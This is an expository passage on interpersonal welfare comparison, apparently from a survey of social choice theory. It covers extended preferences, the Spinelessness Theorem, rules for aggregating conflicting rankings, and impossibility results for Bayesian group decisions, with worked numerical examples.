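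Greaves and Lederman show that without acceptance, comparisons of well-being can go in a circle. Suppose that in one world Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker, and that in another world they have swapped careers. They keep their own values in both. These scores show how much knowledge and money each would gain:

| | Knowledge | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Olga as an academic | 3 | 1 |
| Olga as a banker | 2 | 4 |
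| Neil as a banker | 1 | 3 |
| Neil as an academic | 4 | 2 |

Olga ranks lives by knowledge and Neil ranks them by money, no matter who lives them. Everyone else cares about both. Assume that a world is better for a person if she prefers it for herself, and that one position is better than another if everyone would prefer to be in it.

1. Olga prefers being an academic, so she is better off as an academic than as a banker.
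2. Olga as a banker has more knowledge and more money than Neil as a banker. Everyone would rather be her, so she is better off than he is.
3. Neil prefers being a banker, so he is better off as a banker than as an academic.
4. Neil as an academic has more knowledge and more money than Olga as an academic. Everyone would rather be him, so he is better off than she is.

Olga the academic is therefore better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

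Nobody's own preferences are circular. Olga would rather be Neil the academic than Neil the banker, although Neil prefers banking, and Neil would rather be Olga the banker than Olga the academic, although Olga prefers academia. The principle of acceptance forbids both of these preferences. If Olga had to rank Neil the banker at least as high as Neil the academic, she could not also hold both preferences that everyone in the example shares, because her ranking would then be circular. So acceptance prevents the problem, but only by stopping people from always preferring a life with more knowledge and more money.

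The arguments for acceptance are weak. Harsanyi compared acceptance to consumer sovereignty, the idea that a person's interests depend on her own preferences and not on what others think is good for her. But Quinn can agree that Petra should choose her own dinner and still prefer being Petra and eating fish to being Petra and eating meat. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that Quinn can consider Petra's position only by becoming her in imagination, so his reaction must match hers. Greaves and Lederman answer that two people can imagine the same thing accurately and still react to it differently.

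### The trilemma

Greaves and Lederman argue that anyone who derives well-being comparisons from extended preferences has three bad options. She can contradict people's preferences about their own lives, accept that most people's lives are incomparable, or make each person's ideal preferences depend on everyone else's. The choice depends on what we require of "rational and fully informed" preferences.

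#### Overriding people's own preferences

A person is usually understood to be rational and fully informed if she knows the relevant facts and has consistent preferences. Olga can meet both conditions and still think someone with a banker's values would be better off as an academic. Acceptance is therefore false, and a theory that is consistent with everyone's shared preferences must sometimes imply that people are not better off with what they prefer for themselves.

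Adler is willing to accept this. Someone who cares deeply about a friend may know that the friend prefers an indulgent life and still want a healthier one for him, because caring about a person doesn't mean treating his opinion as final. For readers who find this too paternalistic, Adler also offers a version of his account that includes acceptance, limited to self-interested preferences. His main version is coherent, but it abandons the claim that a person's own informed preferences determine what is good for her, a claim that extended preferences were meant to rescue.

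#### Leaving lives incomparable

A defender could instead adopt a stronger requirement of rationality, that if one position is at least as good as another, a rational and fully informed person must rank it at least as high. This requirement need not rely on a standard of well-being independent of preferences. If well-being depends on preferences, someone who knows everybody's preferences can work out which positions are better, and it would be irrational not to rank them accordingly.

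Acceptance now follows. If Neil finds banking at least as good for himself, then it is at least as good for him, and Olga must agree. But suppose they still disagree about whether it is better to be Olga the academic or Neil the banker, each ranking their own position higher. If either position were at least as good as the other, both people would have to rank it at least as high, and one of them doesn't. So the two positions are incomparable.

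One dissenter is enough to produce this result. If a single rational person thinks education makes a life worse, we can't say that an educated person is better off than an uneducated one whose life is otherwise the same. Greaves and Lederman expect any large population to contain a rational dissenter on almost every comparison, including those of health and pleasure.

Some incomparability is easy to accept. Broome thinks there may be no fact about whether the academic or the financial adviser has the better life. Adler suggests that if well-being is just what informed people agree on, there should be no fact about it where they disagree. A defender can add that the worst cases of incomparability might disappear, because some people who regard education as a curse might change their minds if they knew more. But the theory doesn't guarantee this, and one eccentric person who didn't change their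 mind could still prevent a planner from saying that a child who catches malaria loses more than someone who gives up five dollars. More permissive ways of combining conflicting extended preferences don't help, because they violate the requirement that rational people's rankings follow the facts about who is better off.

#### Making everyone agree

The remaining option is to require that rational people's extended preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. Rational people can then never rank two incomparable positions, and full coincidence follows because everyone must match the same facts. On this option, at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational.

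Greaves and Lederman accept that this position is consistent and may be the best one available to a defender, but they find its consequences strange. Normally we could discover Robert's ideal preferences by studying Robert and working out what he would want if he were better informed. On this position, his ideal preferences also depend on what other people would want. They might have been different if Sarah had never existed, even if he has no particular concern for her. And if Robert has to change his fundamental values to reach agreement, it is unclear why the result should count as what is good for *him*.

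The explanation is also circular. It explains the facts about well-being by what rational people prefer, but rational preferences are those that match these facts. Greaves and Lederman compare this to claiming that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic. A defender could avoid the circularity by naming something that makes the shared preferences correct, such as pleasure or knowledge, but then she would no longer need preferences to explain who is better off.

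#### Other sources of comparison

Greaves and Lederman recommend that supporters of preference-satisfaction theories look for an alternative to extended preferences, and they sketch two possibilities. One is to judge how good an option is for a person by its place in her own ranking, so that everyone's third-worst option is equally good for them. This resembles Borda's method, and it can't distinguish the two travellers, because they rank the cities in the same way.

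The other option is to treat strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We already seem to do this when we say that one child wants a scoop of ice cream more than another child does. This could explain why one traveller has more at stake, but Greaves and Lederman know of hardly any work on the idea.

### Preferences that change during a life

So far, we have assumed that each person has the same preferences throughout life. But suppose Neil cares about money at 25 and about knowledge at 55. Whether his career in banking was good for him seems to depend on which preferences we use. Greaves and Lederman find it unappealing to judge a whole life by the preferences held at a single moment, but they think the other proposals that they know of are no better. They therefore set the problem aside and assume that preferences stay constant.

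Broome gives an example to show how difficult the problem is. In it, comfort is addictive, so the more you have, the more weight you give it. One possible life has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and another has 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. You will prefer whichever life you lead, so your preferences don't show which is better for you.

A 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari has this problem. In the model, drinking whisky now strengthens the taste for it later. Yaari assumed that a change is good for the drinker if it raises her utility at one time and doesn't lower it at any other. But early drinking may raise her later utility only because of the formula chosen to represent her later preferences. A different formula for the same preferences can make her later utility fall, just as U rose with age and V fell.

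Extended preferences suggest that we could instead treat Neil at 25 and Neil at 55 as two people, each at the centre of a different extended alternative. The younger Neil could then have preferences about being the older Neil, with the older Neil's values. Greaves and Lederman point out that if extended preferences let us compare people, they would also let us compare these stages of a life, and we could combine the comparisons into a measure of how well the whole life went.

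But this depends on solving the original problem. The younger Neil may think the older one would be better off making money, while the older Neil thinks the younger one would be better off studying. They then disagree just as Olga and Neil did, and the same circle can appear within one person's life.

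## Combining conflicting views of how lives compare

If people's extended preferences conflict, as Olga's and Neil's do, anyone who wants preferences to determine who is better off needs a rule for combining them. The rule takes each person's ranking of extended alternatives, or positions, and returns a single relation that specifies when one position is at least as good for the person who occupies it as another is for the person who occupies that one. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, investigate what such a rule could look like. They think the whole approach fails for other reasons, but they set those aside in this paper.

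### The Strong Pareto Rule

Adler proposed a very cautious rule in his 2012 book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*. Under this Strong Pareto Rule, one position is at least as good as another if and only if everyone finds it at least as good.

Suppose a million people compare being a healthy teacher with being the same teacher in constant pain. If 999,999 of them prefer being healthy and one is indifferent, the healthy position is better. But if that one person comes to slightly prefer being in pain, thinking it builds character, neither position is at least as good as the other, so the two are incomparable.

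Even very rare dissent can have this effect. If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dissenting about a pair of positions, the chance that a town of 100,000 people contains no dissenter is about 1 in 22,000.

The problem is worse if we count every extended preference that a rational person could have, as Adler sometimes suggests. If rationality requires only consistency, reversing any rational ranking gives another rational ranking. Any two positions that some rational person ranks strictly are then incomparable. Counting only people's actual preferences avoids this argument, but it leaves the dissenters Greaves and Lederman expect in any large population. Either way, we could no longer say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which is the kind of fact extended preferences were supposed to explain.

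### The Spinelessness Theorem

One response is to look for a rule that can overrule a few dissenters. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of positions as well as outcomes, but some of his conditions are too strong here. There may be no fact about which of two very different lives is better, so the ranking may not need to be complete, although a government may need a complete ranking because it has to choose something. Some rankings of positions may also be irrational, so the rule need not handle every combination of rankings. People's preferences over lotteries also provide utilities, but Sen's rescaling argument shows that these make no difference if we keep the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

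Greaves and Lederman therefore keep reflexivity, weak Pareto and IIA, drop completeness, and replace Arrow's other conditions with these:

- Quasi-transitivity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Ties need not be transitive.
- Sufficient diversity: there is a set of positions such that, for any four of them, people could hold any combination of orderings of those four.
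- Anonymity: within that set, the rule treats people alike, in a sense adapted to extended preferences.

By the Spinelessness Theorem, any rule meeting all six conditions gives everyone a veto over every pair of positions in the set. If even one person strictly prefers x to y, then y cannot be better than x.

A veto leaves open whether a disputed pair is incomparable or tied. One rule meets all the conditions if people's own preferences are transitive. It treats two positions as equally good unless everyone strictly prefers the same one. This is no improvement, because a single dissenter could make Queen Victoria count as exactly as well off as the slave. The rule also produces odd ties. Olga the academic would tie with both Neil the banker and a slightly healthier Neil, even if everyone agreed that the healthier Neil was better off.

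If ties must be transitive too, the Strong Pareto Rule is hard to avoid. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, proves this for a related problem. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on what a group of ideal advisers would prefer, and Adler asks what the facts would be if the advisers disagreed. He assumes that there are at least three options and that the advisers could have any transitive rankings, complete or not. The Strong Pareto Rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, is then the only rule that always returns a transitive result and satisfies IIA, weak Pareto, ordinary anonymity and the further Pareto condition that an option is at least as good as another if every adviser finds it so.

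### Treating people alike

Ordinary anonymity means that the result stays the same if people exchange rankings. This suits Adler's advisers, but each extended alternative concerns a particular person. It seems reasonable for Ana's opinion to count for more than Ben's on whether selling or keeping the house would be better for Ana. Suppose she thinks selling would be better for her, and Ben thinks keeping it would be. If they exchange rankings, the result will change under a rule that gives priority to Ana's opinion about her own life. Such a rule violates ordinary anonymity, although it need not favour Ana unfairly.

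Greaves and Lederman's version swaps Ana and Ben both as holders of preferences and as occupants of positions, and requires the result to change in the same way. If Ana's opinion has priority when we compare Ana's possible lives, Ben's must have the same priority when we compare Ben's possible lives.

The theorem applies even though this condition allows such priority. If two of Ana's possible lives are in the diverse set, Ben has a veto over whether one is better for her than the other.

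### Why everyone gets a veto

Arrow's proof shrinks a decisive group until one person is left. This step relies on completeness, which implies that if society does not rank x above z, it ranks z at least as high as x. Without completeness, society can leave x and z unranked, so the shrinking may stop earlier. Weymark showed in 1984 that it stops at an oligarchy of the kind Gibbard found, a decisive group whose members each have a veto.

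Field expansion still works, so a group that can impose its preference on one pair against everyone else's opposition is decisive over all pairs. Now take a decisive group with as few members as possible, and suppose that one member, Ana, has no veto. Then there is some profile in which she prefers y to x but society ranks x above y. Keep everyone's ranking of x and y from that profile, and add a third position z as follows:

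| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | y, then z, then x |
| The rest of the decisive group | x and y as before, then z |
| Everyone else | z, then x and y as before |

By IIA, society still ranks x above y. It ranks y above z because the whole decisive group does. By quasi-transitivity, it ranks x above z. But the rest of the group prefers x to z, while everyone else, including Ana, prefers z to x. The rest of the group is therefore decisive, which is impossible because we started with the smallest decisive group. (If Ana is the only member, society ranks x above z although everyone prefers z to x, which violates weak Pareto.) So every member has a veto.

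There can be only one oligarchy. Suppose there were two, and Ben belonged to one but not the other. If everyone in the group without Ben preferred x to y, society would have to rank x above y. But if Ben preferred y to x, his veto would prevent this.

Anonymity implies that the oligarchy includes everyone. If it included Ana but not Ben, swapping the two throughout would give a second oligarchy for the same rule, but the rule has only one.

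### Restricting what people could prefer

Sufficient diversity concerns the preferences people *could* have, so the fact that almost everyone agrees that constant pain makes a life worse is not enough to refute it. Greaves and Lederman think that we could rule out enough rankings to make the condition false only by calling some consistent preferences irrational because of what they favour. That would rely on a standard of well-being other than preferences.

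A defender might reply that a rule only has to work for people's actual preferences. Perhaps one rule determines who is better off in our world, and a different rule would apply in a world where many people preferred pain. Greaves and Lederman answer that we can combine these rules into a master rule, which assigns to each preference profile the comparisons that are true wherever people have those preferences. If preferences determine well-being, worlds with the same preferences must have the same comparisons, so the master rule never contradicts itself, and its domain is as diverse as before. The defender also can't impose weak Pareto or IIA only on the rule for our world, since any reasons for these conditions apply equally to other worlds.

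Counting every rational preference escapes the theorem, because there may then be only one profile to combine. But every ranking in that profile has a mirror image, so it is hard to see how preferences could make one person's position better than another's.

In Adler's version of the problem, advisers have little room to disagree about some sets of options. It is hard to believe that an ideal adviser would rather have 100,000 babies tortured than ten, or ten than none. But advisers might rank a physical injury, a loss of liberty and a period of suffering in any order. If the possible disagreements about a set of options are limited enough, majority rule satisfies all of Adler's conditions for that set, and nobody has a veto.

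However, Adler adds the condition that the same pattern of preferences must produce the same pattern of results in any two sets of equal size. Under this condition, the Strong Pareto Rule must apply even to the uncontroversial sets if, for every set, there is another of the same size where all profiles are possible. The condition is less convincing for extended preferences, because we may have good reason to compare two of Ana's possible lives differently from how we compare one of her lives with one of Ben's.

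### Betterness that is not transitive

Rules can avoid vetoes if they don't have to satisfy quasi-transitivity. Suppose one position is better than another if more than two thirds of people prefer it. Of ten people, four rank the positions x, y, z; three rank them y, z, x; and three rank them z, x, y. Seven prefer x to y, and seven prefer y to z, so x is better than y and y is better than z. But only four prefer x to z and six prefer z to x, so neither x nor z is better than the other.

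With only three positions, this rule never produces a cycle. A person with consistent preferences can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the steps cannot all have more than two thirds support. Greaves and Lederman accept that avoiding cycles may be all we need for many purposes. Without cycles, nobody can follow the ranking in a circle and pay at each step, and any finite set of positions contains one that no other in the set beats.

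But the threshold has to rise with the number of positions. By the same reasoning, avoiding cycles among 1,000 positions requires more than 99.9% support, which gives a few dissenters almost as much power as they have under the Strong Pareto Rule.

Other impossibility theorems cover rules that merely avoid cycles, but they assume neutrality, meaning that the rule treats all positions alike. Greaves and Lederman reject neutrality, as they reject ordinary anonymity, because a rule could legitimately give special weight to Ana's opinion about her own lives. They therefore think that an acceptable rule that merely avoids cycles might exist. But such a rule would sometimes imply that Olga is better off than Neil, and Neil is better off than Petra, but Olga is not better off than Petra. They suspect that most people would give up preference-satisfaction theories before accepting this.

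### Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives

Greaves and Lederman recommend rejecting IIA instead. They know of no positive argument for it that applies to extended preferences. In elections, IIA removes an incentive to misreport one's preferences, but that is irrelevant here because the question is how people's actual preferences determine who is better off.

Adler finds IIA intuitive for moral comparisons. If a government is comparing a policy that makes people happier with one that gives them more freedom, he thinks it would be odd if how the two compare depended on whether the government was also considering a health policy. But this example varies which policies are available, so it supports menu independence rather than IIA. Adler acknowledges that we might reasonably reject IIA because, together with his other conditions, it makes so many options incomparable.

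#### The Borda rule

Borda's method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and gives nobody a veto. Greaves and Lederman object that if a position's place in a ranking matters this much, we don't need extended preferences, because we could compare Ana's and Ben's lives by where Ana's falls in her ordinary ranking and Ben's falls in his.

This complaint seems too strong. Recall the two travellers who rank the same cities in the same order, although one has much more at stake. Suppose everyone ranks their positions like this:

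| Position | Points from each person |
|---|---|
| First traveller in Cardiff | 4 |
| Second traveller in Cardiff | 3 |
| Second traveller in Amsterdam | 2 |
| First traveller in Amsterdam | 1 |

Going to Cardiff instead of Amsterdam is worth three points to the first traveller and one to the second. We cannot infer this difference from the travellers' own rankings of the cities.

A more serious problem is that the points depend on which positions we list. If we add two lives that everyone ranks between the second traveller's two positions, her gain from going to Cardiff rises from one point to three, although nothing about her has changed.

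Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet have developed other rules that violate IIA. Their rules compare x and y partly on the basis of which options each person finds exactly as good as x or y, and they give a special role to equal divisions of goods. Greaves and Lederman think these rules don't help here, because no extended alternative merits a similar special role.

#### The Kemeny–Young rule

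Greaves and Lederman find the Kemeny–Young rule more promising. It chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a person ranks a pair of lives the opposite way. Suppose seven people rank three lives, a, b and c. Two rank them abc, three rank them bca and two rank them cab. The table shows how many people disagree with each possible ranking about each pair.

| Result | a and b | b and c | a and c | Total |
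|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| acb | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| bac | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| bca | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| cab | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| cba | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

The rule returns bca, with eight disagreements. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so any ranking must overrule at least one of them. The majority for a over b is four to three and the other two are five to two, so the rule overrules the smallest.

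Now suppose that the four people who prefer a to b all hold abc, and the other three hold bac. The rule returns abc, with three disagreements, so it now ranks a above b, although nobody has changed how they rank those two lives. The reversal violates IIA but has a reasonable explanation. In the first profile, most people thought that b was better than c and that c was better than a, which counted indirectly in favour of b over a. In the second, everyone ranks c last, so c provides no reason to overrule the majority who prefer a to b.

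The second result also shows that the rule gives nobody a veto. The rule ranks a above b even though three people think b is better.

#### Using utilities as well

The Kemeny–Young rule ignores the sizes of gains and losses. It also needs a finite list of positions and a way to break ties. Greaves and Lederman therefore suggest looking for similar rules that combine utilities, but they don't propose a specific one.

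Adler argues that degrees of preference have no obvious role in combining moral preferences. It would be strange to say that regulating factory farms would leave a believer in animal rights "more satisfied, morally" than a sceptic. But he thinks we ordinarily compare differences in well-being without difficulty. For example, curing someone's chronic headaches could make a bigger difference to his life than buying him a larger television.

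Greaves and Lederman point out that Harsanyi's theorem restricts the possible rules. If the observers and the final ranking satisfy its premises, and strong Pareto also holds, well-being must be a weighted sum of the observers' utilities. The remaining problem is how to choose the weights.

One natural approach is to scale each observer's utilities from zero to one across all positions, then give each position the number closest to all the observers' utilities for it. If we measure closeness by squared distance, that number is the average of their utilities. For example, if three observers give a position 0.2, 0.3 and 1, its combined utility is 0.5.

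This is relative utilitarianism applied to observers. Because each observer's scale covers everyone's lives, the two travellers need not have the same range, and the first can still have far more at stake than the second. But the result depends on which positions set the ends of the scale. An observer who thinks one imaginable torment is vastly worse than anything else will give nearly the same number to all ordinary lives, and so will have little influence over how they compare.

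### Planners with different comparisons

Economists have studied a similar problem under the name of extensive social choice. Kamaga (2006), in *Extensive social choice and the problem of paternalism*, traces the framework to work by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In a common version, several planners each estimate everyone's well-being under every option. Suppose two planners disagree about how much the sale of the house would affect Ana and Ben:

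| | Sell: Ana | Sell: Ben | Total | Keep: Ana | Keep: Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Planner 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Each planner can compare the siblings' gains and losses. But if we add the planners' totals, the result depends on the units each planner uses. With the original numbers, selling wins by 9 to 8. If we triple all of planner 2's numbers, every comparison she makes between the siblings stays the same, but keeping wins by 18 to 15.

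In *Valued Opinions or Opinionated Values* (1992), Roberts proved that even under very favourable conditions, one individual's opinions about how lives compare must be dictatorial. Society can weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss, but it has to use one person's opinion about how large each is.

In *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Roberts (1996) instead asks how to merge the planners' opinions into a single set of comparisons. If each planner can compare only levels and differences of well-being, the merged comparisons must again be those of one planner. If the planners' scales also have a true zero, so that ratios are meaningful, we can raise each planner's numbers to a fixed power, which serves as her weight, and multiply the results.

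Ooghe and Lauwers (2005), in *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice*, identify several ways to avoid a dictator. We can assume more about the scales, allow comparisons between different planners' scales, or let the social ranking be incomplete. One of their rules for scales with a real zero adds the siblings' well-being for each planner and then multiplies the planners' totals. In the table, selling wins 18 to 15. Tripling planner 2's numbers triples both products, so selling still wins, 54 to 45. If the planners share a unit and only their zero points are arbitrary, we can add all the numbers.

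These rules are precise, but they need scales that extended preferences don't provide. The zero and unit of an observer's vNM utilities are arbitrary, so the result of multiplying or adding them depends on how we set the scale. We could perhaps put the zero at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, but the product rule would then fail for lives worse than neutral.

#### Opinions about other people's lives

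Kamaga considers a society whose citizens make the comparisons themselves, so Ben may disagree with Ana about what is good for her. In this simplified version of Kamaga's example, everyone agrees that the choice between x and y makes no difference to Ben or Cleo.

| Opinion of Ana's well-being | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 4 | 2 |
| Ben's | 3 | 5 |
| Cleo's | 4 | 4 |

Adding the numbers gives a tie. With the other numbers in Kamaga's example, some of Ooghe and Lauwers's rules select y, so Ben's opinion of Ana's life prevails over her own.

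Kamaga shows that if two options must tie whenever two people disagree in this way, however large the two differences are, then every option must tie with every other. Suppose Ana rates her well-being as 4 in one option and 3 in another, and all other ratings are equal. In a third option, she rates it as 2, but Ben rates her well-being one point higher than in the first two. Ana and Ben disagree about how the third option compares with each of the others, so it ties with both. The first two options must then tie with each other, although Ana thinks she is better off in the first and nobody disagrees.

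Kamaga proposes giving each person's opinion of her own life more weight than her opinions of other lives. If opinions about one's own life count double, x wins in the table, because Ana's difference of 2 counts as 4 against Ben's 2. This rule gives Ana the kind of priority that Greaves and Lederman's anonymity condition allows, without giving anyone a veto. But it assumes that Ana's points and Ben's points are the same size, which their extended preferences alone cannot establish.

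### Making do with approximate comparisons

We may be able to make useful judgements about policy even if we accept that many lives are incomparable. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) starts from cases that seem clear. If Zara and her family are comfortable and safe, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no fact about who is better off, or we may have no way to find out.

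One of Pivato's models uses a jury. Each juror ranks all positions, but must follow each person's own ranking of the circumstances she could be in. One position is at least as good as another only if all the jurors agree that it is. This rule applies the Strong Pareto Rule to a smaller group. Pivato requires unanimity because even a 66% threshold could produce cycles.

An incomplete ranking of positions can still settle some choices. Suppose Isolde and Jack both want the last ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde is a pianist who has wanted to go for months, while Jack would just like an evening out. Otherwise they are about equally well off. The jury might agree on this order, from best to worst:

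1. Isolde with the ticket
2. Jack with the ticket
3. Jack without it
4. Isolde without it

Isolde would be better off with the ticket than Jack would be with it, and Jack would be better off without it than Isolde would be without it, so giving Isolde the ticket is better. In general, Pivato counts one outcome as at least as good as another if we can match the people in the two outcomes one to one so that each person in the first is at least as well off as their match in the second. The argument uses no utilities and would work even if the jury could not compare most other positions.

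This method doesn't work if Isolde is so depressed that she would be worse off than Jack whoever got the ticket. If she got it, nobody would be as well off as Jack would have been with it. Pivato's approximate version of egalitarianism still favours giving Isolde the ticket. It counts an outcome as at least as good as another if everyone in it is at least as well off as *somebody* in the other. If Isolde gets the ticket, both she and Jack are better off than she would have been without it.

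Pairing people also fails if a wealthy 51% of the population would each lose a little and a destitute 49% would each gain a lot, because there are too few winners to pair with the losers. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, handles such cases by comparing gains and losses instead of levels. A policy is an improvement if it raises total well-being on every scale that fits the comparisons we can make. If there are 100 people, and on every such scale each loss is at most 1 and each gain is at least 5, total well-being rises by at least 49 × 5 − 51 × 1 = 194. The policy is therefore an improvement, even though we can't say exactly how much anyone gains or loses.

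This approach works when people disagree about how large a gain is but roughly agree on its limits. It doesn't help if some of them think the gain is a loss. If one juror thought Juan's life in the camp was better than Zara's comfortable one, the jury could no longer rank Zara's position above his. We could exclude jurors with such views, but their preferences might be perfectly consistent, so to exclude them we would need to know something about well-being that doesn't come from preferences.

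## When people disagree about the probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries, whose probabilities everyone accepts. Most real choices are between acts, and people can disagree about how likely each state of the world is. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and Ben thinks it is 20%. As before, Ana wants the painting and Ben wants the piano, and each has a utility of 1 for getting their item and 0 otherwise. They compare two plans:

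| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather plan | Only Ana gets her item | Only Ben gets his item | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance plan | Each has a 70% chance of their item | Each has a 70% chance of their item | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both siblings prefer the weather plan, so by the ex ante Pareto principle society should prefer it too. But if society gives their utilities equal weight, it prefers the chance plan, whatever it believes about the rain. Exactly one sibling gets their item under the weather plan, so total utility is always 1, while the chance plan has an expected total of 1.4.

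### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered a group that first settles its probabilities and its utilities, and then maximises expected utility. They made these assumptions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group has them too.
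- The group never chooses an option when another would be better for its members by their own lights (Pareto optimality).

They proved that the group's probabilities must then always be those of one particular member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that the problem remains even when beliefs and tastes are not handled separately. His theorems, like Harsanyi's, concern a single profile. He assumed that society and every individual satisfy Savage's axioms for subjective expected utility, and that society respects an ex ante Pareto principle.

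In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin reached the same results in Anscombe and Aumann's simpler setting, which has finitely many states and allows an act to yield a lottery in each. His example is an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank possible new policies. The insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities, so he can only combine their rankings. Mongin assumes that the experts and the insurer all maximise subjective expected utility, and that how much a person values an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

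The theorems also require some diversity. Beliefs are independent if nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's, which is possible only if there are at least as many states as people. Tastes are independent if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. The table shows what follows from each kind of diversity, treating utility functions as the same if they differ only in their zero point and unit.

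| Pareto condition | Beliefs are independent | Tastes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Society is indifferent if everyone is | Society has one person's utility function, or its reverse | Society has one person's probabilities |
| Society strictly prefers what everyone strictly prefers | Society has one person's utility function | Society has one person's probabilities |
| Strong Pareto | Impossible unless all utility functions are the same or reversed | Impossible unless all probabilities are the same |

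If beliefs and tastes are both independent, the first condition forces society's ranking of acts to match one person's ranking or reverse it, and the second makes that person a dictator. With two people, these results hold whenever their probabilities differ and their utility functions are neither the same nor exactly opposed. Strong Pareto rules out even a dictatorship. If Ana is the dictator and is indifferent to whether Ben gets the piano, society must be indifferent too, but strong Pareto requires it to prefer the outcome Ben prefers.

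### Matching the weights state by state

Let pᵢ(s) be the probability that person i gives to state s. Her value for an act is her expected utility, calculated with these probabilities. For much the same reason as in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes society's value a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights wᵢ. Apart from a constant,

society's value = w₁ × (person 1's expected utility) + … + wₙ × (person n's expected utility).

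Society also maximises subjective expected utility, with its own probabilities q(s) and utility function. If we apply Pareto indifference to outcomes that are certain, society's utility function must be a weighted sum of individuals' utility functions, with weights aᵢ. We now have two formulas for the same value.

Start from the outcome where neither sibling gets anything, and give Ana the painting in state s only. By the first formula, this adds w(Ana) × p(Ana, s) to society's value. By the second, it adds q(s) × a(Ana). We can do the same for anyone who cares about something that nobody else cares about, so for every person and every state

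q(s)aᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(s).

If we add this up over all the states, we get aᵢ = wᵢ, because the probabilities on each side sum to 1. For anyone whose weight is not zero, we can cancel the weights to get q(s) = pᵢ(s), so that person must share society's belief. Since Ana and Ben disagree about the rain, only one of them can have a nonzero weight.

The siblings' numbers show what goes wrong. If w is 1 for both, the first formula becomes

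society's value = (0.8u(Ana) + 0.2u(Ben) if it rains) + (0.2u(Ana) + 0.8u(Ben) if it stays dry).

Ana's utility counts four times as much as Ben's in the rain and a quarter as much in dry weather. But a single social utility function weights their utilities in the same ratio whatever the weather. Society can't fix this by choosing a different q, because q(rain) multiplies both siblings' weights by the same number, so the ratio in the rain stays at 4 to 1.

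The same equation suggests why separating beliefs from tastes leads to a dictator in Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem. If the weights depend only on tastes, two people with positive weights would keep them even in profiles where their beliefs differ, and the equation would fail there.

The argument has exceptions when people's tastes are not independent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo think the chance of rain is 80%, 40% and 20%, and Cleo's utility always equals Ana's minus Ben's. Give their expected utilities weights of 1, 3 and 1. In the rain, Ana's utility has a weight of 0.8 directly and 0.2 through Cleo, for a total of 1. Ben's has 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 directly and −0.2 through Cleo, also a total of 1. In dry weather, the totals are 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for Ana and 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 for Ben. Society can therefore add Ana's and Ben's utilities equally in both states and put the chance of rain at 50%, which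 none of the three believes. This social ranking satisfies strong Pareto and gives everyone a positive weight. But when there are many outcomes to rank, it would be a remarkable coincidence for one person's tastes to depend on other people's so exactly.

### Utility that depends on the state

An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and money is worth less to someone who is about to die. Mongin therefore asked whether the impossibility depends on assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If we drop this assumption altogether, society can satisfy all the Pareto conditions for any profile of beliefs. It can use a different utility function in each state, for example by counting Ana four times as much as Ben when it rains and a quarter as much when it doesn't.

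As a result, society no longer has an identifiable belief. We can describe its ranking of acts by saying that it thinks rain is 50% likely and has a utility of 1.6u(Ana) + 0.4u(Ben) in the rain. We get the same ranking if we say that it thinks rain is 80% likely and has a utility of u(Ana) + 0.25u(Ben) in the rain, provided we adjust the utility for dry weather to match. Mongin doesn't regard this approach as a real solution, since an agent whose choices fit any probabilities at all is hardly acting on her beliefs.

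A method by the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind recovers the missing probabilities. They ask how a person would rank acts *if* she accepted some given probabilities. Her answers show how much she cares about each outcome in each state. Her actual ranking then shows which probabilities she really holds. Mongin applies Pareto indifference to both rankings, with the same given probabilities for everyone. The hypothetical ranking fixes weights bᵢ for society's utility that are the same in every state, and the actual ranking gives

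q(s)bᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(s).

This is nearly the earlier equation. If people's tastes are independent in every state in a group, such as the various kinds of good weather, then society's relative probabilities within that group must be the same as one person's.

The result is weaker than the original because tastes may not be independent everywhere. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers. In good weather the adventurous one cares only whether they climb or canoe, and the quiet one cares only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather neither has a preference among the four, so it causes no trouble if they disagree about how likely different kinds of bad weather are. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility limits the impossibility to some events without removing it. He also doubts that people can make sense of questions about what they would prefer if they had someone else's probabilities.

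### Weaker standards of rationality

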